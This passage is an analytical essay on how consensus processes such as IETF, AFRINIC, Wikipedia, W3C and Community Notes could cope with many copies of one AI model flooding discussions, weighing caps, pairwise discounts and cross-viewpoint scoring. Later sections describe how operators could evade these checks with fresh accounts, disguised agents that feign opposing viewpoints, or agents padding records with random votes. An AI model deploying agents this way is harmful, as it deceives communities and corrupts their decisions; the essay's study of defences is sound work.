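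A community could measure how narrow a model's opinions are. It could take a hundred disputes that ended before anyone used agents, give copies of the model the same background the editors had, and compare how the two groups divided. If editors split 60 to 40 on a typical dispute and the copies split 95 to 5, a crowd of those copies would make the community look far more united than it is. The comparison would not show which side was right, and the community would need to keep the copies from recalling how the disputes ended.

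## Whether judging arguments removes the need to count heads

The similarity between copies matters only if someone treats their number as evidence. A closer who considered only the reasons given could ignore how similar the copies were. Twenty copies giving the same reason would add one reason to the discussion, and a copy that spotted a real flaw would deserve an answer even if few others had noticed it.

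A closer who judged arguments instead of counting heads would not need to find out who runs which account, guess at authorship from style or ask anyone for a credential. Strangers who used the same model would each still have a say, and the community would still benefit from anything agents got right. Mike Burns (2026), in *RPD Digest, Vol 222, Issue 92*, argued for this approach in July on the policy mailing list of AFRINIC, the registry that manages internet addresses for Africa. Burns considers it an ad hominem to discount an argument because an AI wrote it, and wrote, "It is the arguments that matter, not the speaker." Burns made one exception, for people who use AI to swamp the list.

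### A hundred supporters and a hundred recruits

In one of Resnick's two examples of this principle, a working group with over 100 active participants broadly agrees on a protocol. A few of them object that the protocol will congest the network and has no way to back off when that happens. Nobody replies to them. The chair issues a last call, a final request for objections, and 100 people answer that the document is ready. The group still lacks even rough consensus, because it has ignored the objection. This would also be true if the objectors had lost interest, since Resnick applies the rule even to an outsider who raises a substantive issue once and disappears.

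The other example reverses the numbers. Half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group, and one of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm in the draft with an elegant new one that runs especially well on that expert's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm works acceptably on the same hardware and that a new one is riskier. The chair finds rough consensus for keeping the old one. The proposer then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, and they all post the same short message supporting the new algorithm.

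The chair writes back to each of them, restates the group's reasons and asks for any further information, but nobody answers. Some of the recruits work in sales and marketing and thought they were voting. The chair can now set aside all hundred objections and declare rough consensus, though Resnick calls it "rough in the extreme" and thinks this is probably the hardest call a chair can face. A hundred experienced developers who repeated the objection without responding to the answer wouldn't reopen the question either, so the recruits' lack of expertise isn't the deciding factor.

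The results in both examples should be the same if copies of a model replaced the people. The congestion objection to the first protocol would still be unanswered even if a hundred agents approved the protocol, and an objection that had already been answered would be no stronger if a hundred agents repeated it.

The number of people who hold a view still matters when a group accepts a flaw in exchange for something else. No proof can settle how much congestion is acceptable for a faster protocol, so the chair has to find out what the participants think. A hundred agents couldn't refute the congestion objection, but they could make it look as if the group had considered the problem and decided to live with it. Resnick forbids chairs to rely solely on many participants calling an objection invalid and requires a justification, but agents can write justifications too.

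### When the recruits can answer

In June, Eliot (2026) predicted on the RFC Editor working group's mailing list that AI agents would sign up for IETF accounts and start taking part. "Just imagine what rough consensus will look like THEN," Eliot wrote.

Resnick's recruits could be identified because they stayed silent when the chair asked for further information, but an AI agent will nearly always supply some. Suppose the objector runs a hundred agents instead of recruiting colleagues. One replies with a benchmark from a different processor, another raises a possible patent claim, and a third describes a failure on a network that may not exist. Some of these points may be sound, so the chair can't dismiss them unread. Under the rule about unanswered objections, the group has to consider each one that raises a new issue.

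Judging arguments instead of counting heads gives a lot of power to anyone who can produce objections quickly. If an agent can write an objection in a minute and the group needs an hour to check and answer it, an operator who runs the agent for four hours creates 240 objections and 240 hours of work for the group. If one in twenty is right, twelve of them identify real flaws, so the group would also be wrong to ignore them all.

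A volunteer with a good objection may stop replying because of a sick child or a deadline. Agents don't have these interruptions, so a chair who still treats persistence as a sign of a serious objector will favour agents over volunteers. It would be better to ask objectors for something others can check, such as a short program that makes the protocol congest a simulated network. An agent may well provide one, but the group then has a test result, which usually takes less time to check than an essay.

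### A flooded mailing list at AFRINIC

Six weeks after Eliot's message, AFRINIC's working group on address policy faced a dispute close to Resnick's second example. It was about AS-SETs, named lists of networks that operators use to build filters for internet traffic. Two operators can give their lists the same name in different databases, and a filter built from the wrong one can cut a network off. In May, *Require newly created AS-SETs to have hierarchical names* (Bensley, 2026) proposed that every new name begin with a network number that only its holder may use. The co-chairs found rough consensus at a meeting on 24 June and ran a last call from 16 to 31 July.

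During the last call, 19 participants objected in 101 posts, according to AFRINIC's *Ratification Report for the Policy Proposal, Hierarchical Names for New AS-SETs* (2026). Participants also argued, in 63 messages, about whether AI had written a cluster of the objections or somebody had coordinated them. Nobody has proved either. One participant, Ben Roberts, thought it highly likely that automated agents were posting through several email accounts. One objector openly used AI for drafting but denied that the software was taking part, and accepted responsibility for every message. The objectors could have been one person, or many people who shared an opinion, a template or a model.

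On 21 July a co-chair, Haitham El-Nakhal, reminded the list that the number of opponents did not count and that repeating an objection would not influence the outcome. The next day, Noah (2026) asked for moderation in *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02* and quoted the reminder in full.

The co-chairs then did roughly what Resnick recommends. They grouped the posts into eleven themes and answered nine. They ruled that one of the remaining two was not a policy objection and that the other was not new. Fourteen participants had argued that a registry should only keep records and that the proposal expanded its authority, and their argument received one entry in the table and one answer. Six other themes, including what happens to a name when its network number changes hands, came from one participant each and also received one entry each. The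 co-chairs wrote that they had judged the arguments on substance, regardless of volume or authorship. They recommended the proposal, and AFRINIC's board ratified it on 25 September.

So a large number of objections, whoever wrote them, did not stop a proposal whose supporters had answered them. This was a fairly easy test, because the co-chairs had already found consensus and knew many of the supporters from meetings. If many agents had instead agreed with the chairs' earlier finding, they might have attracted much less scrutiny.

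The objectors also had more to say than Resnick's recruits. According to the co-chairs' dates, seven of the eleven themes first appeared on or after 23 July, following the reminder that objections had to be new and justified. Most of these seven were narrow technical points. Perhaps people had since studied the proposal, or perhaps somebody had given a model a better prompt. Either way, the co-chairs had to read and assess these points.

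They may have missed one objection. On 27 July an objector pointed out that the staff's impact assessment listed a lookup service called RDAP as affected by the proposal, although RDAP's standard query format doesn't cover AS-SETs. None of the eleven themes mentions this. It may be a small error for staff to fix, with no bearing on the policy, but Resnick allows rough consensus only when a group has purposely dismissed an issue, not when it has overlooked one. Readers of the report can't tell which happened here.

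The co-chairs succeeded, but the process took a lot of people's time. El-Nakhal complained that subscribers, chairs and staff had to read every post, which is the burden the W3C's Advisory Board had warned about. At three minutes each, reading all 101 posts would have taken a person about five hours. Roberts reported that the number of posts had caused some people to "switch off".

Driving participants away may be more damaging than creating a false impression of dissent. In the same thread, Mike Silber asked Burns (2026) whether the apparently crude campaign was really a sophisticated attempt to drown out other participants until they left. If so, it could succeed even though the chairs gave the extra messages no weight. Fewer experienced people would be left to examine the next proposal, and whoever was willing to keep posting would have more influence.

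The dispute also shows how much depends on what a chair accepts as a reason. Kroon (2026) quotes messages from it in *RPD Digest, Vol 222, Issue 124*. Andrew Alston argued that objections must have a technical basis and show that a policy would cause harm or be impractical. Jordi Palet added that a last call is for raising weaknesses people had overlooked. An objector answered that the choice between a binding policy and an ordinary operational change was a legitimate concern, even if the software would work either way.

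Under Alston's standard, the objection that fourteen participants shared hardly counts. Under the objector's standard, it is a serious complaint about who gets to make binding rules, and the number of people who share it matters because it bears on whether participants accept AFRINIC's authority. But even a careful reader can't tell from the argument alone whether one person holds it or fourteen do.

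### Whether closers and readers ignore numbers

Communities that say they judge arguments still tend to notice how many people make them. Resnick wrote the guide to rough consensus partly because many of the IETF's actions had become "indistinguishable from voting". At AFRINIC, the co-chairs' report describes two objections as "Raised once". One was that operators could register attractive names before the new rule took effect and repurpose them afterwards. The co-chairs noted that a supporter had answered this on the list, but they did not assess the objection themselves. A strict reader of Resnick would want to know why they recorded the number, since an objection is no weaker when only one person thinks of it.

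Wikipedia's debates over deleting articles provide a large body of evidence on how closers decide. Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, assembled more than 400,000 of these debates and tested how well programs could predict the result from the discussion. Such predictions can show that comments and outcomes are correlated, but they cannot show on their own that closers count heads.

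Suppose the better-argued side is also the larger one in 90 discussions out of 100. A closer who only counts heads and a closer who only weighs arguments will reach the same result in those 90, so a tally of the bolded choices would predict at least 90% of results even if no closer looked at it. The two closers would differ only in the other ten. If the actual closer sides with the larger group in eight of those ten, numbers probably matter a good deal, even though the tally's success rate rises only from 90% to 98%. A crowd of copies is dangerous in discussions like those ten, where more participants support the weaker case.

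There are also too few closers. In *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied 7,316 requests for comment from seven years and interviewed ten people who often closed them. They found that many discussions that could have benefited from a formal closure never got one. Doubling the length of discussions would make the shortage worse, and a tired closer is more likely to fall back on a rough head count.

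Experiments suggest that readers who try to disregard repetition may still be influenced by it. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which an opinion seemed more widespread in a group when one member repeated it. Hearing it several times from one person had nearly as much effect as hearing it from several people, even when participants knew that only one person was speaking. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to memory, because a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily and so seems more common.

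Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people discount agreement that comes from a shared source. Participants read several reports that supported the same conclusion. The reports relied on separate primary sources in one condition and on the same primary source in the other. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both conditions, even immediately after saying that agreement between separate sources was more believable.

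People don't always fail this way. Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, found that people gave more weight to separate sources when the experimenters made it clear that the sources were independent. None of these participants was closing a discussion, and an experienced closer who has to publish a reasoned statement may do better. But commenters on a talk page seldom say where they got their opinions, so closers usually face the version of the task that people do badly.

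Repetition also affects what other participants are willing to say. Resnick warns that when people sense overwhelming support for a proposal, someone may keep quiet about what could be an essential concern. If a hundred agents praise the protocol in the first hour, the one engineer who suspects that it will cause congestion may assume that others have checked and say nothing. The chair then can't weigh that concern, however carefully they judge the arguments that were posted.

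### Auditing the reasoning of agents

Software can avoid some of these problems by comparing reasons directly. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes the reasoning each agent in a group has written on a question, splits it into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. This produces a tree that forks wherever agents start to reason differently. Another model, the auditor, reads the steps leading up to the fork and the next few on each branch, then picks the branch with better support.

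In one problem about ordering pizza, one branch mixed up the quantities for different sizes, and another added a guest, Kate, who wasn't in the problem. The auditor rejected both and chose an answer that only a minority of the agents had given.

An ordinary auditor might prefer the branch that more agents had taken. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues trained theirs on forks where the right branch sometimes had more support and sometimes less. Across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, auditing was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

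The difference is larger than average on the questions that matter here, those where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. The table separates these from questions the majority got right, for both school arithmetic and a harder mathematics competition.

| Method | Arithmetic, majority right | Arithmetic, only a minority right | Competition, majority right | Competition, only a minority right |
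|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full answers | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
| A model solves the problem again | 77% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| Auditing at the forks | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

The majority's scores of 100% and 0% follow from how the researchers sorted the questions. The auditor's 65% and 82% are real gains, but the same auditing sometimes overturns a majority that was right.

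Whether auditing is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is right and how often only a minority is. If the majority were right on 85 of 100 arithmetic problems, only a minority on 10, and no agent on 5, auditing would get about 89 right at the rates in the table, compared with 85 for voting. If the majority were right on 95 and only a minority on 2, auditing would get about 94, one fewer than voting. Yang and colleagues found smaller gains with stronger models, although auditing still did better than voting. On the arithmetic problems, auditing added 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model they tested and 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest. All of these models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

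A closer could use the same approach by hand. If two groups disagree over the news site, the closer can look for the specific claim where their reasoning diverges. Both may accept that the site published an interview with a scientist, while one group says the scientist confirmed the interview and the other says the scientist denied it. Checking that one claim is quicker than rereading forty comments, and the result doesn't depend on how many people are on each side.

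Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing method can do little when the agents reason almost identically or none has found the right answer. Debate among copies also tends to remove the minority view the method needs. The auditor was trained on questions with known answers, and no such training set exists for deciding whether a registry should make a naming convention binding.

### Merging, limiting and sponsoring objections

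Participants in the AFRINIC discussion made several proposals for protecting readers' time, most of which targeted repetition and flooding rather than AI. Oaiya (2026), one of the participants, found that near-duplicate messages made new arguments hard to spot and wanted moderators to act against duplication regardless of the tool used.

Another participant, Lu Heng, suggested a web page with the disputed policy in the middle and the arguments for and against it on either side. An AI system would group repeated arguments and flag new ones, and anyone could see and appeal its classifications. El-Nakhal (2026) replied in the thread but didn't take up the idea, accepting AI for personal summaries and proofreading while asking people to stop posting "systematic, repetitive, hollow" exchanges.

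A supporter of the naming proposal had already tried something similar. In *Hierarchical AS-SETs objector analysis*, hvisage (2026) gave the list's archive to Claude, which reduced 161 messages from 23 accounts to five distinct arguments. This is close to the four themes that had appeared by then, according to the co-chairs' dates. But hvisage had asked Claude to explain *why* the messages could be classed as astroturfing (a fake grassroots campaign), so Claude was likely to give reasons to think they were. Grouping arguments is a less ambitious task than deciding who is behind them, and it can be useful even where those decisions are unreliable.

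Whoever groups the objections can also lose an awkward one by merging it with an easier one. The objector who raised the point about RDAP said that a supporter may explain why an objection has been answered but should not be the final judge of it. A neutral person should therefore check the groups, and each group should link to the original posts so that the people who wrote them can challenge the grouping. A workable test is whether one answer would deal with every objection in the group. Two objections at AFRINIC sound alike but need separate answers. One was that somebody could register the same name in another database, and the other was that a correctly named list could contain an ambiguous one.

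Merging saves time for people who arrive later, but someone still has to read the originals, and posting limits protect that person too. An objector proposed first giving clear notice that the volume was counterproductive, and imposing limits only if it continued. Burns trusted moderators to block reworded repeats, while Silber wanted clearer criteria so that nobody could accuse the moderators of taking sides.

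Communities could limit how many *unresolved* objections an operator may have at once, instead of setting a fixed quota of posts. A fixed quota could stop an agent from reporting a serious flaw because it had used up its allowance on trivial ones. With a limit of two unresolved objections, the operator with 240 objections would have to choose two, and could submit another whenever the group settled one. This gives the operator a reason to submit the strongest first, and moves the work of sorting objections from volunteers to the person who generated them. The limit fails if the operator secretly uses 120 accounts, so enforcing it requires the same evidence about who runs which accounts that closers need when they count support.

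Some forums limit posting without needing this evidence, by letting people post freely only after they have built up a reputation. A message that Hameed quotes on a W3C mailing list calls this a trade-off, because a newcomer may have something legitimate to contribute but lack the standing to say it. Such a rule would exclude people like Resnick's passing outsider, who notices one real problem and leaves.

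The remaining proposal is to require a person to vouch for each objection. On the mailing list of ARIN, a North American registry, Fernando Frediani argued that no AI should post in a discussion among humans. Burns (2026) replied in *Slow summer*, asking whether the list should ignore the best arguments if they came from AI. In a later message, Burns wondered whether requiring a human to post was "a distinction without a difference", since a human can repeat what a model wrote.

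The requirement makes a difference if the person has to do more than post. Eliot wanted RFC authors to confirm on a form that they take responsibility for their work, once when they submit it and perhaps again shortly before publication. A working group could similarly ask objectors to confirm that they have read the objection, believe it and will answer questions about it themselves rather than hand them to an agent. Participants could ask those questions on a call or at a meeting, where El-Nakhal noted that they get to match faces to email addresses. One person could still sponsor twenty objections, but would need to understand all twenty, which would take the sponsor's time as well as everyone else's.

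An objection that a protocol causes congestion can be correct even if nobody sponsors it, so a group that rejected every unsponsored objection would sometimes publish a broken standard. The group could instead keep those objections on a separate list and discuss one only after any participant adopts it. Objections that come with a test could be checked without a sponsor. If an agent supplies a program that it says will make the protocol fail, one engineer can run it on an isolated machine and report what happens.

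## Rules that cap or discount support from one source

Several communities limit the combined weight of people with the same employer when they fill committee seats or take formal votes. Colleagues are a little like copies of one model because they share training, habits and sometimes instructions. These limits are therefore the closest existing equivalent to a rule about many copies of a model.

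### Caps on people who share an employer

The core developers of the programming language Python elect a five-member steering council to govern it. Under *PEP 13* (2018), which is still in force, at most two members may work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the sixth candidate replaces the lowest-ranked of the three, and this repeats until the council meets the limit. If a member later changes jobs and breaks the limit, a member must resign.

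PEP 13 says that the core developers trust council members to put Python ahead of their employers, but that "the mere appearance of any one company dominating" the language could harm it. When developers were choosing between rival constitutions, a participant in the forum thread *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee if two candidates work the same company?* likewise explained that the limit on council members from one employer didn't come from an expectation that people would be untrustworthy. A council member can therefore lose a seat under the limit without anyone having to show that the member did something wrong.

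The IETF has a similar limit on the nominating committee that chooses candidates for its leadership. The committee's chair draws ten voting members at random from a pool of volunteers. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) allows no more than two members with the same primary affiliation, so the chair skips any third and draws again. Unlike Python, the IETF lets members stay if they change employers mid-term, even if three of them then work for one company. Knodel (2026), in a July draft proposing further rules for the committee, treats the limit as current and notes that it guards against only one kind of imbalance.

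Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, calculated how much protection the limit gives. Suppose 300 ordinary volunteers are in the pool and an organisation wants an even chance of getting six of the ten seats. Without the limit, it would need to enter 365 volunteers. Because the limit allows each organisation only two seats, it would need at least two allies, and the three would have to enter 771 volunteers between them.

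This protection works only if people state their affiliations honestly. Volunteers can qualify by logging in to three online meetings over at least eight months, possibly for free. Duke warned that one person could do this under several names. He had in mind a person with spare time, but an AI agent could also log in to the meetings.

The *Technical Steering Committee (TSC) Charter* of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, allows no more than one-fourth of the committee's voting members to be affiliated with the same company. The stated reason is adequate representation for "diverse stakeholders". If a job change breaks the limit, the committee must immediately remove voting status from someone at the over-represented company. The charter also keeps members' choices secret while a vote is open, so that early votes don't influence later ones.

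The W3C goes furthest in limiting support from one source. Its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), part of its rulebook, allows each organisation at most one vote in a working group, however many people it has sent. Parent companies and their subsidiaries count as one organisation, as do members linked by a consulting contract that affects their W3C work. Groups are supposed to vote only when discussion has failed. Even without a vote, a chair who records a decision over objections is expected to know which participants work for the same organisation and to "weigh their input accordingly".

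The W3C adopted a new version of these rules in August 2025. The list of main changes in W3C (2025) doesn't mention the rule of one vote per organisation. A related rule covers the council that hears formal objections, whose members don't represent their employers. If two council members with the same affiliation cast identical ballots, the ballots count as one. W3C's *Minutes* (2025) quote this rule as current in October, when the group that maintains the rulebook discussed a case the rule didn't cover, in which more than two members briefly share an affiliation. The group accepted a change under which those members' votes cancel out if they can't agree.

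In 2017 the W3C considered changing the default to one vote per participant. The working group on CSS, the language for styling web pages, then had 19 participants from Google, 11 each from Apple and Microsoft, and 8 from Mozilla. One member, L. David Baron, feared that a company could add people to win a vote. Charles McCathie Nevile, who edited the rulebook, replied that a company doing 75% of a group's work might reasonably deserve more than one vote. Alvestrand (2017) pointed out that people can pack a per-participant vote by bringing a hundred friends, or a per-company vote by persuading friendly companies to join, and that standards bodies had seen both. But adding companies takes longer, costs more and is harder to hide, so Alvestrand preferred one vote per company.

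### Whether a model can take the employer's place

A cap on support from any one model fails Alvestrand's test because an operator can move ten agents from one model to another in minutes by changing a setting, and nobody else on the mailing list will notice. Getting ten companies to join the W3C, by comparison, takes months and membership fees. A cap on support from any one developer's models is no better, because an operator can open accounts with several developers in an afternoon.

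A person's employer is also easier to identify than the model they used. Most people have one main employer and know who it is, and colleagues can often confirm it. An editor may ask three models about the same question, or use a product whose maker doesn't say which model it runs. Many companies also build products on the same open-weight model. The W3C handles a comparable problem by requiring related companies to disclose their ties, but an editor can't disclose a relationship between two models if only their developers know about it.

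The reasons for the two caps also differ. The four bodies limit employers because a company can direct its staff, because other people may fear that it does, or because seats should go to a range of interests. These are all concerns about whom a vote represents, and none of the bodies argues that colleagues make the same mistakes. A model's developer doesn't usually tell its customers what to think about a news site, and it doesn't pay their salaries. The case for limiting a model is that its copies share errors, which makes their votes weaker evidence but is no reason to take away anyone's say.

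Employer caps don't stop anyone from taking part. If two Google engineers already sit on Python's council, a third can't join it but can still propose changes, review code and vote in the council election. But if a wiki allowed only two supporting comments from users of any one model, every later editor who had consulted that model would have no say.

A model cap makes more sense for a panel of AI reviewers that a project appoints itself, because the project knows which models it has chosen and nobody loses a vote. A ten-place panel with the IETF's limit of two would need at least five models. The gain may be small, since even leading models from different companies share many errors. But the cap at least prevents the project from counting ten runs of one model as ten separate reviews.

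The model's developer matters more when it has a stake in the result, as it would in a standard on AI training. An affiliation rule can then cover both the developer's employees and the agents it runs. A chair could also follow the W3C's less strict instruction and examine reasons that came from the developer's model more closely, while still counting each engineer who consulted the model.

### Discounting pairs who often agree

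Instead of asking people what they have in common, a community could infer it from how they have behaved. The best-developed methods come from quadratic funding, a way of sharing out a pool of money among projects according to small donations from the public. If donors give a project the amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project's subsidy is:

subsidy = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)² − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

Multiplying out the square leaves one term for each pair of donors, equal to 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ). A project with one donor gets no subsidy, and a project with many donors gets a large one, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of donors. Each pair of donors therefore counts as new evidence that the public values the project.

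In *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (2019), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained how two people could exploit this formula. If they each give $10,000 to a fake project that they own, the formula pays a subsidy of $20,000, and they also get their donations back. They could get any amount by donating more.

Buterin's remedy multiplies each pair's term by a coefficient that shrinks as the pair's record of joint support grows:

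coefficient for donors *i* and *j* = *M* / (*M* + sum of √(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ) over all projects)

The constant *M* sets how quickly the discount takes effect. If *M* is $100, the two fraudsters' coefficient is 100/10,100, or about 0.01, and their subsidy falls from $20,000 to $198. However much they donate, their subsidy can't exceed $200. Two strangers who each give $1 to the same project and share no other projects have a coefficient of 0.99, so they lose only about 1% of their subsidy. The discount depends only on a pair's donations, so nobody has to decide whether the pair conspired.

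Later designs discount support from people in the same group. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen's *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (2023) introduces their 2022 paper, which uses information about people's social connections to resist collusion. In its simplest form, the method adds up the contributions within each group, takes the square root of each total, and adds the square roots. If nine people each contribute 1, the result is 9 when each belongs to a different group and 3 when they all belong to the same one. The full method also reduces the credit for agreement between groups whose members are connected.

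The same idea works for votes. *Plural Voting Model*, a guide based on the 2022 paper, gives an example with five voters, three of whom know each other. The option that does better on ordinary counts loses by 3.46 to 4.56 because the method discounts the three connected voters. A crowdfunding platform has used a related method with real money. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, trace the problems with the platform's earlier quadratic formula to the assumption that donors are isolated and selfish.

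### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

In Community Notes, on the social network X, contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X looks for notes to publish that get high ratings from people who usually disagree, rather than those with the highest average ratings.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Birdwatch*, which was then the feature's name. A statistical model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

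predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user tends to be. The two *f* terms describe the viewpoints of the user and the note. The user is likely to rate the note higher if these terms have the same sign and lower if the signs differ. The model estimates every term at once from past ratings, without viewpoint labels, and the main division often resembles left against right. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the support for the note that viewpoint can't explain, and it must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear as helpful.

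The fitting procedure penalises large values, with a penalty five times as large on the *i* terms as on the *f* terms. So when viewpoint could explain a note's ratings, the model tends to attribute them to viewpoint rather than to the note.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, two notes could come out like this:

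| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | *i*ₙ | Shown as helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.65 | Yes |

Note A is slightly more popular overall, but only because one side has more raters. Another thousand raters from that side would raise Note A's average but leave its *i*ₙ at 0.30, which makes the method attractive against a crowd of copies. The method doesn't establish that Note B is more accurate, though, because Note A could be true and still unwelcome to the ten raters on the other side.

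X has also let developers run AI note writers since a pilot began in July 2025. In the pilot, an AI writer could propose notes only on posts where people had requested one, and it had to earn the ability to write by producing notes that raters found helpful. X labelled the AI-written notes. AI writers could not rate notes, and human contributors rated the AI writers' notes by the same test as all others.

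In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who included members of the Community Notes team, argued that AI can draft far more notes than volunteers can, but that people should decide which ones help. They also warned that writers might learn to produce persuasive notes that are wrong, and that too many drafts could overwhelm the raters.

The ban on AI raters stops copies from voting, but people can still ask a model how to vote. If contributors on the left and the right both accept the same model's answer that a note is accurate, the note will appear to have support across viewpoints, even though both sides relied on one source. The method is built to find disagreement between viewpoints, so it would miss a mistake that everyone shares.

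### Twelve people and twenty copies under each rule

In the earlier example, twelve people and twenty copies of one model discuss whether a news site invented interviews. Suppose eight people say it did, while four people and all twenty copies say it didn't. If every account counts equally, the copies' side wins 24 to 8.

The employer caps give different winners depending on how a community adapts them. If the model gets one vote, as at the W3C, its side loses to the eight people by 5 to 8. If the copies can supply at most a fifth of the votes, the share of seats the IETF allows one employer, three of them count and their side still loses, by 7 to 8. Node.js' limit of a quarter allows four copies and produces a tie. Python's limit of two-fifths prevents one employer from holding a majority on a small council, but in this discussion it allows eight copies, enough for their side to win by 12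 to 8.

Pairwise discounting does worse. Treat each comment as a contribution of 1 and set *M* to 10. Suppose any two copies have backed the same side in 190 earlier discussions, giving them a coefficient of 0.05. Any other pair, whether two people or a person and a copy, has done so in ten, giving a coefficient of 0.5. Adding up the coefficients for each side gives:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Coefficient | Score |
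|---|---|---|---|
| Among the eight people | 28 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Among the twenty copies | 190 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Among the four people who agree with them | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between those four people and the copies | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |

The copies' side wins by 52.5 to 14. The method gives almost no weight to the copies' agreement with each other, but each of the four people on their side still forms a separate pair with each of the twenty copies. If all twelve people had opposed the copies, the people would have won by 33 to 9.5. The copies need only two human allies to win. An operator who can't make agents look independent can therefore get almost the same benefit by having them support whatever a few real people already want.

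Grouping the copies removes most of this advantage. Under the square-root method, twenty copies in one group count as 4.5, and if the people are all unconnected, the copies' side wins by only 8.5 to 8. But the group's weight still grows as copies are added. A hundred copies would count as 10 and four hundred as 20, although copies that always agree provide no more evidence than one.

Under the Community Notes method, the result depends on who may rate the two possible findings, that the site invented the interviews and that it didn't. If the copies can rate, the main division in past ratings may well be between copies and people. In that case, the finding that the site didn't invent the interviews gets full support from the copies and one-third support from the people. The average is 0.67, so with μ still at 0.2, the finding's *i*ₙ is 0.47 and it passes. If only people can rate, and no viewpoint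 divides them, the finding that the site invented the interviews has two-thirds support. Its *i*ₙ is also 0.47, so it passes instead.

A test designed to stop a majority from overwhelming a minority therefore gives the copies half the influence, as much as all twelve people together, if it wrongly classifies them as a separate viewpoint. Adding more copies does not increase that share.

| Rule | Who prevails |
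|---|---|
| Every account counts | The copies' side, 24 to 8 |
| One vote for the model | The eight people, 8 to 5 |
| Model limited to a fifth of the votes | The eight people, 8 to 7 |
| Model limited to a quarter | Neither, 8 to 8 |
| Model limited to two-fifths | The copies' side, 12 to 8 |
| Pairwise discount | The copies' side, 52.5 to 14 |
| Square root of each group | The copies' side, 8.5 to 8 |
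| Cross-viewpoint test, copies rate | The copies' side |
| Cross-viewpoint test, only people rate | The eight people |

If the model is the good one from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, the eight people have a 56% chance of being right, so a rule that sides with the copies loses little. If it is the bad one, which is right 40% of the time, the eight people have an 88% chance. A community that doesn't know which model it has therefore risks much more by siding with the copies than by siding with the people.

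These results apply only to the question of fact, not to whether editors want to cite the site.

### Honest agreement and disguised copies

Any discount based on past agreement will also penalize people who agree honestly. A reply to Buterin's proposal, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, gives the hypothetical example of people who have never met but all care about climate change and always vote for proposals on it. Over the years their discounts grow until their votes hardly matter. Wikipedia has many such people, such as editors who turn up whenever someone proposes weakening the rules on living people. With *M* at 10, two of them who had supported the same side 90 times would have a coefficient of only 0.1.

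A fairer discount would account for how much more often two people agree than their general accuracy or the popularity of each side would predict, as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure does for models. It could also let old votes expire. Neither change helps the climate voters much, because they do agree more than chance would predict. It is better to discount agreement only when it serves as evidence about a fact, not when people are saying what they want.

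The fairer measure is easier to cheat. Suppose two copies always agree in the ten discussions their operator cares about and vote at random in ninety others about commas and category names. They will agree in about 55 of the 100 discussions, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Buterin's original coefficient resists this trick because it adds up joint support and ignores disagreements. But it is 1, meaning no discount, for two accounts with no shared history, so an operator can use new accounts.

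Disguised agents can also defeat the cross-viewpoint test. An operator could train some agents to rate like the left and others like the right, wait until the method has assigned them those viewpoints, and then have them all approve one false note. If ten honest raters on each side rejected the note and twenty agents on each side approved it, the average rating on both sides would be 0.67, and the note would pass with an *i*ₙ of 0.47.

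A community could give more weight to agreement in contested discussions, where an operator would lose something by having its agents disagree for show. It could also test declared models on questions that the operator didn't choose. The test would miss undeclared agents, so the community would still have to work out who runs which account.

### Short records and processes that claim not to vote

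These methods also need more data than most consensus processes produce. The 32 participants in the example form 496 pairs. To estimate one pair's rate of agreement to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a community would need about 96 discussions in which both members took part. Im and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia's requests for comment has roughly a thousand a year across the encyclopedia, and few pairs of editors will have both taken part in 96 of them. Community Notes can use its method because contributors rate large numbers of notes with a click.

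Copies of a known model don't need such a long record, since anyone with access can ask the model a hundred old questions in a day. The results go out of date when the developer releases a new version. They are also a poor guide to people who consult the model, because those people may take its advice on some subjects and ignore it on others.

A last objection is that numerical weights don't belong in a process that claims not to vote. If an IETF chair announced that a proposal had passed by 8.5 to 8, participants would argue about the half vote and about who had put them in which group, instead of discussing whether the protocol works. Someone whose objection was given a coefficient of 0.05 but no reply could rightly complain. The figures would also look more objective than they are, since *M*, the groups and the threshold can each change the result.

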